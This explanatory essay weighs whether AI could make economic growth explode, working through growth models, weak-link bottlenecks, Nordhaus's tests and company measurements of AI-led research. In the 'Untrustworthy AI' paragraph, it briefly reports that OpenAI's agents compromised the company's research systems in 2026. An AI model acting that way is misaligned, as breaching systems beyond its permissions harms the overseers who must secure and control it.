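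Demographic stagnation is therefore a serious possibility if people rather than machines continue to do the research, since the remedies with the best evidence only delay it. But it would take a long time, because in the central United Nations projection the world's population is almost the same in 2100 as at its peak, and a sustained decline would begin only in the next century. Machines could take over research in the many decades before stagnation mattered much.

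### Physical limits

Population growth can't sustain income growth forever either. If the population grew by 1.16% a year, the rate Jones's ideal government would choose, there would be more than five people for every square meter of land after a thousand years.

Holden Karnofsky (2021) makes a more general argument in his Cold Takes essay *This Can't Go On*. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, output would multiply by about 3 × 10^70. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Nothing can travel faster than light, and the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so people couldn't reach most of those atoms in 8,200 years. Karnofsky concludes that the present growth rate, which seems normal to everyone alive, can only last for a brief part of history.

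Energy would become a limit much earlier if its use rose in step with output. Wood Mackenzie's figures imply that the world uses about 660 exajoules a year. After about 440 years of 2% annual growth, the world would use energy as fast as the Earth absorbs it from the Sun.

The usual reply is that output measures value, which doesn't have to rise in proportion to materials or energy. A better medicine may contain no more atoms than a worse one. Wood Mackenzie expects world energy use to peak in 2035 and then decline while the economy keeps growing. Possible designs are also plentiful. Even a deck of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, nearly all of which have never occurred.

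This reply makes the limit much harder to locate, but probably doesn't remove it. Once people were using all the matter within reach, the value they got from each atom would have to double every 35 years for 2% growth to continue. People might still want food, space and energy, and if the supply of these stopped growing, they would probably take up a growing share of spending and slow overall growth. People also have a limited number of hours each day to enjoy anything. It is hard to imagine what an income 10^70 times today's would mean for someone with a human brain, although this doesn't prove that such an income is impossible.

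If output has any limit, however high, growth at a constant positive rate will eventually reach it. Growth must therefore approach zero at some point in every scenario, unless output collapses first. The date depends much more on the growth rate than on the limit. At 2% growth, output would reach Karnofsky's limit in 8,200 years, and squaring that limit would only double the time to 16,400 years. With his original limit, it would take about 81,000 years at 0.2% growth and 620 years at 30%.

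These are the latest possible dates for each growth rate, and growth could end much earlier for other reasons, including a shrinking population. The physical argument also doesn't rule out centuries more of steady growth, or a period of explosive growth, before growth ends. Three centuries of 2% growth would leave the economy far below the limit set by the number of atoms. Explosive growth would reach physical constraints sooner. If energy use grew with output at 30% a year, it would match the sunlight the Earth absorbs within about 33 years.

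## Could AI make growth accelerate again?

Most growth models imply that AI could make growth accelerate again if machines became able to do nearly everything workers do. Growth stopped accelerating when rich societies no longer turned extra output into more people, but they still turn it into more machines. If AI systems could do people's jobs, societies could add labor by building more machines. If AI systems could also do research, extra output would again lead to more researchers, now machines rather than people, and their ideas would raise output further.

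### An economy run by machines

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review the arguments on both sides. When they wrote it, both worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The simplest version of their model has output of

Y = A·K,

where K is the stock of machines, including the computers that run AI, and A is the level of technology. There is no term for workers because machines do all the work. Doubling the machines, robot staff included, doubles output.

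Suppose society invests a share s of its output in new machines, which never wear out. Capital, K, then grows by s·A·K a year, so its growth rate is s·A. If each dollar's worth of machines produces 30 cents of output a year (A = 0.3) and people invest 20% of output, capital grows by 6% a year. It would keep growing at that rate unless technology improved. If better technology doubled A, the rate would rise to 12%. So growth keeps accelerating as long as technology keeps improving.

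Machines also do the research in this model. If society spends a constant share of output on it, technology grows at the rate

a·Y^λ·A^(−β).

This is the research equation from the semi-endogenous model, with output in place of the number of researchers. More output pays for more research, which improves technology, which makes capital and output grow faster.

### How much do harder ideas slow the loop?

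To see the effect of β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, set λ to 1. Over time, the model settles into a pattern in which technology's growth rate rises in step with capital's, which is proportional to A. That requires Y·A^(−β) to be proportional to A, so A must be proportional to Y^(1/(1+β)). The growth rate of output rises with A, so this is the hyperbolic equation with

B = 1/(1+β).

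B is positive for any value of β, so while machines do all the work, research getting harder weakens the loop but can't stop it. The table shows how large this effect is.

| β | Rise in output that doubles the growth rate | Years from 3% growth to 30% | Years from 10% growth to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2-fold | 30 | 7 |
| 1 | 4-fold | 60 | 13 |
| 3.1 (US economy) | 17-fold | 123 | 27 |

With the US value, better technology alone would take more than a century to raise growth from 3% to 30%. Whether growth explodes within a few decades therefore depends mostly on how fast people can build machines that replace workers, because that speed determines how high growth is when the loop starts.

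The result also depends on the assumption that doubling the machines doubles output. If land or some other input stays fixed, doubling everything else might multiply output by only 2^d, with d below 1. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth then accelerates if

λ/β + d > 1.

They take λ/β to be about 0.32, based on estimates by Bloom and colleagues, so d, the share of production that comes from inputs people can accumulate, has to be above about 0.68. Capital accounts for only about a third of production today. Adding labor would bring the total close to 100%, with land and natural resources making up the rest.

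### Easy substitution between machines and workers

Growth can speed up even if machines can't replace everyone, as long as firms can easily use machines instead of workers. Economists measure how easily firms can do this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of machines to workers when workers become 1% more expensive relative to machines. Substitution is easy enough for growth to speed up when σ is above 1.

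A standard formula for output is

Y = A·(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

In the table, technology and the number of workers stay constant while the number of machines grows. Capital's share is the fraction of income that goes to the owners of machines in a competitive market.

| Machines (today = 1) | Output if σ = 2 | Capital's share | Output if σ = 0.5 | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
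| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 4.3 | 76% | 1.8 | 9% |
| 100 | 30 | 91% | 1.98 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 266 | 97% | 2.00 | 0.1% |

When σ is 2, workers matter less and less as machines accumulate, and output eventually rises almost in proportion to the number of machines. The economy then behaves like Y = A·K, although people still work. When σ is 0.5, output can at most double, however many machines people build, because each machine needs workers alongside it.

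Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in the US economy lie between 0.45 and 0.87, according to a survey that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, so machines have been poor substitutes for labor as a whole. The case for explosive growth therefore assumes that AI will replace labor more easily than past machines did. This is plausible because the estimates describe machines that needed operators, but past data can't confirm it.

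### Automating production and automating research

Machines could take over the production of goods, the research that improves technology, or both. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) compares models of each case. It finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up the rise in growth but might not cause it alone.

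The condition λ/β + d > 1 helps explain why. If machines do the research but people still produce everything else, d is only capital's share, about 0.33. Adding 0.32 for λ/β gives 0.65, which is below 1, so growth eventually fades if the workforce is constant. If machines do the production too, the sum is about 1.32 and growth accelerates.

Research alone could still be enough if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose more slowly. With d at 0.33, λ/β would have to exceed 0.67. The ratio is about 5 for computer hardware, where β is only 0.2, but nobody has found such a high value for the economy as a whole.

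Trammell and Korinek also find that wages could rise or fall, because total output would grow enormously while workers' share of it shrank sharply. If output rose a hundredfold and labor's share fell from 60% to 3%, total wages would be five times their original level, but if the share fell to 0.3%, they would be half that original level. The result depends partly on how important natural resources are and on which kinds of work new technology makes more productive.

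### Growth from copying workers

Erdil and Besiroglu make a second argument for explosive growth that needs no improvement in technology. They assume that an AI system can do an average American worker's job, and estimate the cost of building one. If the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, hardware with the same capacity would cost roughly $15,000. That is far less than a US worker earns in a year, so investors would keep building more of these systems.

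In their model, the long-run growth rate is about 1,262·s/c^0.7, where s is the share of output invested and c is the cost of one digital worker in dollars. With 20% of output invested, the formula gives these rates.

| Cost of a digital worker | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $1,500 | 150% |

The estimate depends heavily on how much computing a brain does. At 10^16 operations a second, also within the plausible range, the cost is $150,000 and growth isn't explosive. But the price of computing had been halving about every 2.5 years, and at that rate the cost would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

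The calculation is too optimistic for several reasons. It leaves out robot bodies, and an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000. It also assumes that enormous demand for chips wouldn't raise their price. If hardware and other capital lost 30% of their value each year, society would have to invest 40% of its output instead of 20%, a rate some East Asian countries have reached. All the computing hardware in the world at the time of the calculation could run an estimated 100 million digital workers at most.

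Another objection is that there may not be enough buyers for the output. Doubling the number of AI workers, unlike doubling the population, adds no consumers, so the same people would have to consume twice as much. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this, but point out that just giving everyone the living standard of the richest people would multiply output many times without any new technology.

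Their third argument concerns a single large jump in output. In one version of their model, cheaply automating 90% of tasks makes output a hundred times larger, even though people still have to do the rest. If that increase took less than about 17 years, growth would average more than 30% a year. They consider this argument weaker than the other two because it assumes that AI supplies practically unlimited work on the automated tasks. There is a large, separate dispute about how much the remaining tasks would hold back output.

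### Erdil and Besiroglu on the objections

They then estimate how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth, assuming AI can do most or all human work, using terms that correspond to ranges of probability.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% |
| Slow-growing inputs such as energy and land | 10–33% |
| Slow automation | 10–33% |
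| AI systems that people can't trust to do what they want | 10–33% |
| Growth that official statistics miss | 10–33% |
| Research harder than expected | 1–10% |
| Preference for goods and services from people | 1–10% |
| Earlier inventions that didn't raise growth | 1–10% |
| Physical limits | 1–10% |

**Regulation** would have to work in most of the world for decades to stop AI from accelerating growth. Large computing centers are easy to find, so governments could control the first AI systems able to do this. But better algorithms keep making AI cheaper to train, so controls would eventually require far more surveillance. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took out both, and England gave up the bans. Because AI has economic and military value, Erdil and Besiroglu expect its regulation to be closer to nuclear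 arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, than to the tight regulation of nuclear power.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive didn't, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

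**Slow-growing inputs** are a more serious problem than ultimate physical limits because they could constrain growth within years. Only about 1.5% of habitable land is built up, and sunlight could supply about a thousand times the energy people use now, so output could grow about a hundredfold even if it needed land and energy in fixed proportions. At 30% a year, that would take less than 18 years, which leaves room for a burst of explosive growth but not a long period of it.

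Even if there is room to grow, people may not be able to build fast enough. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China grew by about 10% a year for long periods and by 15% in its best years, so the 30% threshold is only twice the fastest rate on record. But China was copying technology that existed elsewhere, whereas a world economy growing by 30% a year would have to expand its mines, power stations and chip factories all at once.

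They also make a rough estimate from history. Since the farming era, the growth rate has risen about 30-fold, and one major bottleneck, population growth, has appeared. A standard rule for estimating rare events then gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before the growth rate rises another tenfold. They lower this figure because labor and capital together seem to be well above the 68% threshold.

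**Slow automation** could spread the gains over so many years that growth never reaches 30% a year. A 10,000-fold rise in output means growth of about 12% a year if it takes 80 years, but 30% if it takes 35. They think automation could plausibly take 30 to 40 years at most, which would put average growth near 30%. They also expect the largest gains near the end, when machines take over the last tasks limiting overall output.

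**Untrustworthy AI** might be too dangerous for companies to use widely, or might need constant human supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a small example. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after its agents compromised its research systems in July 2026. In August, new security rules cut the computing power going to its most advanced class of models by 59% in a week. But its researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the restrictions changed what the company worked on more than how much work it did.

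Erdil and Besiroglu give less weight to the failure of electricity and computers to raise growth, because neither made it possible to manufacture labor. They also think the statistics would capture sufficiently fast growth, at least roughly.

Overall, they judge explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", meaning a 33 to 66% chance, if AI that can do most or all human work arrives. If the nine objections in the table were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be about 24%, using the middle of each range. But they argue that the chance is higher because the objections overlap. For example, very capable AI would help solve several problems at once, and several objections depend on the same assumption about how hard it is to replace human work.

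Their estimate also relies on growth models supported mainly by the long record of population and output. A reader who thinks institutions explain growth better than the number of researchers does should be less confident in the estimate than they are.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching acceleration

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist and Nobel laureate Nordhaus (2017) looked in US data for early signs of a singularity, a point after which computers and AI make growth rise extremely fast. As the substitution table suggests, such signs would show up in ordinary statistics. If machines were becoming good substitutes for workers, capital's share of income would rise toward 100%, productivity growth would accelerate, and the prices of capital goods would fall faster and faster.

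Nordhaus stresses that progress in computing isn't enough to make growth accelerate. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014 without a matching acceleration in economic growth. The economy "does not run on bits alone", since people also need food, and factories need energy and materials.

One of his tests was whether people spend a growing share of their income on the things that technology makes cheaper. If they do, fast-improving industries come to dominate the economy and overall growth rises. He compared prices with spending in 89 categories of consumption from 1929 to 2012. The categories whose prices fell relative to others instead tended to take a smaller share of spending, so rapid progress in them contributed less to overall growth over time.

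In data up to 2014, five of his seven tests pointed against an approaching singularity. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing instead of accelerating. Futurism reports that the other two tests met his conditions. Those two trends were so slow that they implied a date around 2100, and *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports his conclusion that a singularity would not come before then.

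These tests are good evidence that the acceleration hadn't begun by 2014, but weaker evidence about later decades, because extending a trend from that period assumes that machines will keep replacing workers as slowly as they did then. Capital's share of income would start to rise sharply only once machines were already doing much of the work. Nordhaus thinks productivity would probably accelerate greatly if computers could do anything people can. He disagrees with the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who in 1965 expected such computers but only ordinary growth.

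Recent US growth still looks ordinary, at about 2.3% a year in the IMF's figures. Total output is only a rough guide to productivity, because it also depends on how many hours people work. The boom in AI investment complicates the figures too, since building data centers adds to output before the computers inside them make anyone more productive. But the figures don't yet show an acceleration large enough to matter for forecasts over centuries.

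### How much AI research does AI do?

AI research itself has changed much faster. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but it didn't work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

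OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research division did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, people worked more hours than agents. But people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue, and they had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

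Both companies were measuring their own work, and hours of activity are a poor measure of how much anyone discovered. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports METR's estimate that scores on standard tests had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI, though METR considered that figure very uncertain.

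Outsiders can't fully check these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The scores also cover tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may improve fastest on such tasks.

Progress sped up much less than the work that went into it. Anthropic's staff wrote eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and in October they guessed that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that eight times as much code implies that each researcher's total output more than doubled, provided the code was as good as before. Not all of his colleagues agree with his assumptions. As AI takes over the easier steps, the remaining ones limit the pace. OpenAI expects the main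 limits to be the tasks that are hardest to automate and the supply of computing power.

### From faster AI research to faster economic growth

AI research is a tiny part of the economy, and much of what it produces is better AI. Better AI could raise growth in the rest of the economy by speeding up other research and replacing workers in production.

Speeding up research has a limited effect while people still produce most goods. Suppose AI multiplied research effort in every industry by ten. With λ/β at 0.32, technology would eventually be about 2.1 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, because 10^0.32 is about 2.1. Income per head would be roughly three times as high once firms had invested in machines to match. That gain is comparable to more than 50 years of growth at 2%, but growth would then slow again unless research effort kept rising.

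Even that gain might take decades to arrive. An AI system can test new software in minutes, but a drug trial for a slow-moving disease still takes years, and engineers have to build a new kind of power station before they can learn from its faults. Finding new ideas also seems to be getting harder much faster in the economy as a whole than in computing, so rapid progress in AI is a poor guide to how fast other technologies would improve.

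Replacing workers in production matters more. If faster AI research leads to machines that can do most other jobs, labor can be accumulated, which meets the condition for accelerating growth. Claude's growing role in AI research makes it more likely that such machines will arrive early. But it is only indirect evidence of how much of the economy they could run, because a system could do nearly all the work of an AI laboratory and still be unable to repair a roof or care for a patient.

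## How far would tasks that resist automation hold growth back?

If AI ran the laboratories and offices but people still repaired roofs and cared for patients, the effect on growth would depend on whether more of everything else could make up for the scarcity of human work. Economists who doubt this is possible think of most tasks as complements, meaning that each is worth more when the others are plentiful. A weak link is an essential task that limits output however cheap the other tasks become.

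### How scarce tasks set the pace

Jones cites the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, the supply chains that failed during Covid-19, and the ASML machines that chip factories depend on. In computing, a desktop today has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute.

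Suppose a journey takes five hours by train and five by bus. If the train became instantaneous, the journey would still take five hours, so people could travel only twice as often. A simple model of the economy works the same way. Let one group of tasks produce X and the rest produce Z, with total output Y given by

1/Y = a/X + b/Z,

where a and b are constants. If machines make X free and unlimited, a/X shrinks to zero and 1/Y falls to b/Z. In a competitive market, b/Z was originally a fraction 1 − s of the total, where s is the share of GDP that went to the X tasks. Output therefore rises by a factor of

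1/(1 − s).

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. Making half of the economy free would double output, and making 99% of it free would multiply output by 100, so most of the gain comes from the last few tasks.

The formula 1/(1 − s) holds only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5. This elasticity measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the general version, in which output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

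| Share of GDP that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

If σ is 1 or more, making even one task free makes output infinite. The published version of Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* is on the cautious side of this table. In one of its illustrations, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), AI replaces all cognitive labor, taken as half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by just 19%, which matches an elasticity (σ) of 0.2.

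These figures leave out a potentially large gain, because the formula holds fixed the amount of work done on the remaining tasks. People whose old tasks had become free could move to those tasks. If all the released workers and equipment could switch at once and do the remaining work equally well, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − s). With σ at 0.5, making half the economy free would then quadruple output instead of doubling it. Accountants can't quickly become electricians, so the real gain would probably lie between those two figures for years.

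Jones also argues that weak links could make AI's harms arrive before its largest benefits. AI that is superhuman at software engineering adds little to GDP while other tasks hold production back, but a criminal could already use it to attack the financial system or a virology lab.

### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti apply the weak-link model to US data. In the model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms switch to the machine once it becomes cheaper. The two cost the same at that point, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the task then gets cheaper as fast as machines improve.

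In their model, total factor productivity (TFP) grows at the rate

b + k·d,

where k is capital's share of income and d is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. The remaining term, b, covers people getting better at their tasks and every other source of productivity growth. For US private business since 1950, they estimate b at −0.1% a year, k at 0.35 and d at 3.6 percentage points, which gives TFP growth of about 1.2%. Across the five industries they also studied, d ranges from 3.2 points in farming to 9.5 in computers.

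Estimating d requires knowing how many tasks machines have taken over, which no statistical agency counts. The researchers had ChatGPT list a hundred or more tasks that an industry has always needed, then estimate how much of each task machines had taken over by each decade. For private business, the estimated share of tasks automated rises from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks still done by people each year.

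When machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on the ones that are left, so labor looks more productive even if nobody has become better at anything. With an elasticity of 0.3, this effect alone would raise measured labor productivity by about 2.4% a year. The actual figure is 2.3%, which leaves almost none of the growth to be explained by people improving. This is less surprising given that the productivity data already exclude the gains from more schooling. Jones and Tonetti doubt that, without a computer, a graduate today would write essays or invert matrices much better than a graduate in 1950.

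The calculation gives a minimum for d if the tasks that firms automate have higher labor costs than the average remaining task. That assumption seems reasonable, because work that is slow and expensive for people, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines.

The share of growth due to automation depends on what one counts. Switching tasks to machines contributes nothing by itself, for the reason above. But if machines had kept improving after 1950 without taking over any new tasks, private business TFP growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87% lower, because the old machine tasks would have become so cheap that further progress in them hardly mattered. Freezing automation in 1987 would have cut growth over the next thirty years by about half in retail and software, and by 20% in the computer industry. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a seminar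 the two economists gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half".

ChatGPT's count is the weakest part of the method. If the true pace of automation were half as fast, d for private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the finding that machines improve much faster than people would nearly disappear. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the count the key "weak link" in their results and warned that the numbers would change, which they did. In that draft, d was at least 5 points.

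There is better evidence that tasks are complements. Computers' share of US business income rose to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, although computing power kept growing enormously. If firms could easily have used computing in place of other inputs, they would have spent a growing share of their money on it. Nordhaus found the same pattern in consumer spending.

### The simulated futures

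To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add the feedback loop between output and research to the model and let machines gradually take over research tasks too. Weak links slow this loop but don't stop it unless some tasks always need people.

The simulation uses two rates of machine improvement. In the slower case, machines keep improving as they have in private business since 1950. In the faster case, machines everywhere improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Each case has three versions, which differ in how many tasks people still do in the end.

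| Tasks left for people | Past pace | Computer-industry pace |
|---|---|---|
| None after some date | growth explodes, probably after 2100 | income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| A share that shrinks toward zero | growth rises very slowly toward 19% a year | income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| 3% forever | growth rises, then falls to about 0.5% | growth rises steeply, then falls to about 0.5% |

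At the past pace, growth changes very little for decades. In the March 2026 version, it is only 2.5% a year in 2075, and income per head in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. For about 75 years, the three paths are so close that no one could tell from income figures which one the economy was on.

In the updated results Jones showed in May, the faster simulation has growth of 7.3% in 2030 and 13.0% in 2040, when income per head would be more than three times as high as on the old trend. Weak links still delay the explosion. The waiting time for hyperbolic growth is 1/(B·g), which is about 23 years with the March values of B = 1.06 and initial growth of 4.2%, but the simulated economy takes almost 40.

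The dates in this faster simulation can no longer be met, because it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7% a year in the May version, about twice the recent US rate. If the fast phase began in 2027, growth would reach 13% around 2047, still an enormous change within most people's working lives. Jones and Tonetti treat the two speeds as extremes and expect something in between.

The near-term results have been fairly stable across versions. The extra income in 2060 was 19% in January, 13% in March and 15% in May, even though Jones and Tonetti lowered the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3. But they based the slower speed in all three versions on the same historical record, so the similar results can't show whether AI will keep to that speed.

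The long-run results are much less reliable. When people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero, growth in the slower simulation approaches

Φ·n/(1 − Φ),

where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly extra output feeds back into more output. Jones and Tonetti use n = 1% and get Φ = 0.95, which gives 19% a year. If Φ were 0.90, the rate would be 9%. Above 1, as in the January version, growth would explode. And with a constant population, growth would eventually fade to zero for any Φ below 1. Population growth of 1% forever is hard to square with the current birth rates of rich countries, so the 19% shouldn't count for much in a forecast over centuries.

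### Is the past pace of automation a good guide?

Most critics accept the logic of weak links but expect them to disappear sooner. The blog Bayesian Investor objects that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. Earlier machines did narrow jobs, so automation had to advance one invention at a time. A combine harvester, for example, replaced dozens of farm workers but did nothing to automate typing. If AI systems can apply what they learn from one task to others, they could automate many tasks at once.

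If machines each year take over 1.7% of the tasks that people still do, they need about 40 years to take over half of them. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, they need about 17. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general labor by around 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. The blogger thinks Jones and Tonetti's model would produce such growth under these assumptions. That is plausible, because growth also explodes in their model once machines can do everything. If so, the two sides disagree mainly about timing.

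Jones and Tonetti respond with the faster simulation, but this only partly answers the objection, because the simulation's speed comes from an industry that automated quickly before general-purpose AI existed. Jones also points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the US defense agency DARPA held its driverless race in 2005. A machine that can do a task in a demonstration may need many more years before it is cheap and reliable enough to replace people everywhere.

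Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep calming confused dementia patients at night, rewiring renovated buildings and teaching kindergarten for at least several decades, while Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. That date seems early for physical work, even if the software is ready, because someone would have to build and pay for a very large number of robots.

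Some weak links would remain even then. Bayesian Investor thinks they would mostly be things like energy rather than human labor, in which case the elasticity between human and machine tasks would no longer matter much. Conversable Economist adds land, natural resources, and the time organizations and governments take to adapt. Machines can build power stations, so an energy shortage needn't limit growth to the rate at which people improve.

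### Can the economy work around its weak links?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve machines at every task in fixed proportions, whereas companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks, where an improvement is worth most. Jones accepts that weak links earn high returns, which is the incentive Coey describes, but the model doesn't let researchers respond to it. This omission may matter less than it seems, because firms have always had reason to replace their most expensive workers, so the historical pace already includes much of this effort. For it to matter much, AI would have to make directed research more effective than before, which is possible, but the data can't show it.

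Coey suggests several other changes. The model has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI faster than it improves anything else. AI may also make research more productive by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, whereas Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas keep getting harder to find at the same rate as in the past. Finally, the model assumes that either a person or a machine does each task, but the two often work together. If a nurse with an AI assistant can look after twice as many patients, better machines relieve the bottleneck without replacing the nurse.

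Coey also proposes adding digital workers, AI systems that companies could multiply through investment. If these could do every task, the result would be early full automation, which the model already covers, but if they could do only office work, physical tasks would still hold output back. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to model. The literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that at least one recent model allows a growth singularity despite bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough.

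People can also stop needing a task because a new good replaces the old one. Email, for example, removed the need for much of the work of sorting and delivering letters. Jones and Tonetti's list of tasks is fixed, so the model seems to leave this out. They reply that such a replacement appears in the model as a new way of doing an old task. Farmers have always tilled soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. Likewise, email is a cheaper way of sending a message.

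This works well when the new good serves the same purpose as the old one, but less well when it meets a different want, such as a video game that people buy instead of a restaurant meal. If consumers readily moved their spending toward whatever machines made cheap, a shortage of cooks and waiters would matter much less. Jones and Tonetti tried a version in which inventors add entirely new goods, each with its own tasks, and report that many of the predictions stayed the same, though they haven't developed this version fully. The falling income share of computers suggests that such shifts in spending have so far been too small to overcome the weak links.

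### What would tell the two sides apart?

US growth figures should distinguish the two speeds by the early 2030s. Growth should be far above 2% by then if machines everywhere are improving like computers, and close to 2% if automation continues at its past pace. The figures would help little in determining whether a few tasks will always need people, because at the past pace this makes no visible difference to growth this century.

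A more specific test of how far automated tasks can replace other work is whether their share of income rises or falls as they get cheaper. Suppose a group of tasks accounts for 10% of spending, and AI makes them ten times cheaper relative to everything else. Their share falls to about 2% if the elasticity is 0.3, but rises to 26% if it is 1.5, because people buy so much more of them. A falling share would support Jones and Tonetti, while a rising one would suggest that cheap tasks can make up for scarce ones.

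The test works only if it tracks spending on a fixed group of tasks, such as translation or bookkeeping, whether people or machines do them. Total spending on AI could rise just because AI was taking over more kinds of work. Capital's share of all income has the same problem. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that this share can rise even when tasks are complements, because machines take over new tasks faster than the old ones get cheap. In Jones and Tonetti's middle case, by contrast, capital's share stays near its present level while growth accelerates. Nordhaus's capital-share test could therefore wrongly indicate an acceleration or miss a real one.

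Pay in partly automated jobs is easier to observe. There are more radiologists now, and they earn more, than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. Jones attributes this to their other tasks, which become more valuable when a machine helps to read the scans. He expects pay to fall where AI can do the whole job, as it may for Uber drivers. Falling pay across many skilled occupations, despite growing demand for their services, would suggest that the human weak links in them were disappearing.

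The critics' main claim, however, is about the pace of automation, and the most direct evidence would be a repeated count of the tasks that people still do. If machines kept taking over about 2% of them each year, the slower simulation would be the better guide. At 10% a year, half of the remaining tasks would be automated in seven years, and the historical record would no longer be much use for predicting the rest. The count would have to be considerably more accurate than ChatGPT's, since a twofold error is enough to remove most of the measured gap between machines and people.

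## Why do economists rarely forecast beyond a few decades?

Growth forecasts that economists call long-run usually end around 2050. In a 2013 set of slides, Christensen, an economist planning a survey on the subject, listed four existing forecasts, from the European Union, PwC, HSBC and Goldman Sachs, and all four had 2050 in their titles. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared its results with nine forecasts of US growth from public bodies and private firms, and only two of the nine reached the late 2040s.

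### The case for stopping early

Economists have good annual figures for only about a century, and growth in that time has varied a lot from one generation to the next. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics*, report that income per head in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew by an average of 1.2% a year from 1901 to 1930, 2.0% from 1931 to 1960, 2.9% from 1961 to 1990 and 1.4% from 1991 to 2017. A forecast made in 1990 that assumed growth would stay at 2.9% would have overestimated income per head in 2017 by nearly 50%.

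Because growth compounds, the same error in the growth rate produces a much larger error in forecast income over centuries than over decades. If a forecaster expects 2% a year and growth turns out to be 1%, forecast income is 1.3 times actual income after 25 years but 19 times after 300.

Economic theory offers limited help with forecasts over centuries. In the standard introductory growth model, which Robert Solow published in 1956, income per head eventually grows at the rate technology improves, and the model takes that rate as given. This works well enough for a ten-year forecast, which can also use figures on investment, schooling and the size of the workforce. Over 300 years those influences fade, and the forecast just compounds the assumed rate of technological progress. Models that explain technological progress by research instead require forecasts of how fast ideas will get harder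 to find and how many children people will have in 2200.

The economy may also change in ways that can't be predicted from past data. Christensen (2015) is wary of simulations that use historical growth because the process behind productivity isn't stationary, meaning that its average and variability can shift over time. A British forecaster in 1725 had no record of sustained growth to work from, and would have had to anticipate steam power, organized research and the fall in birth rates.

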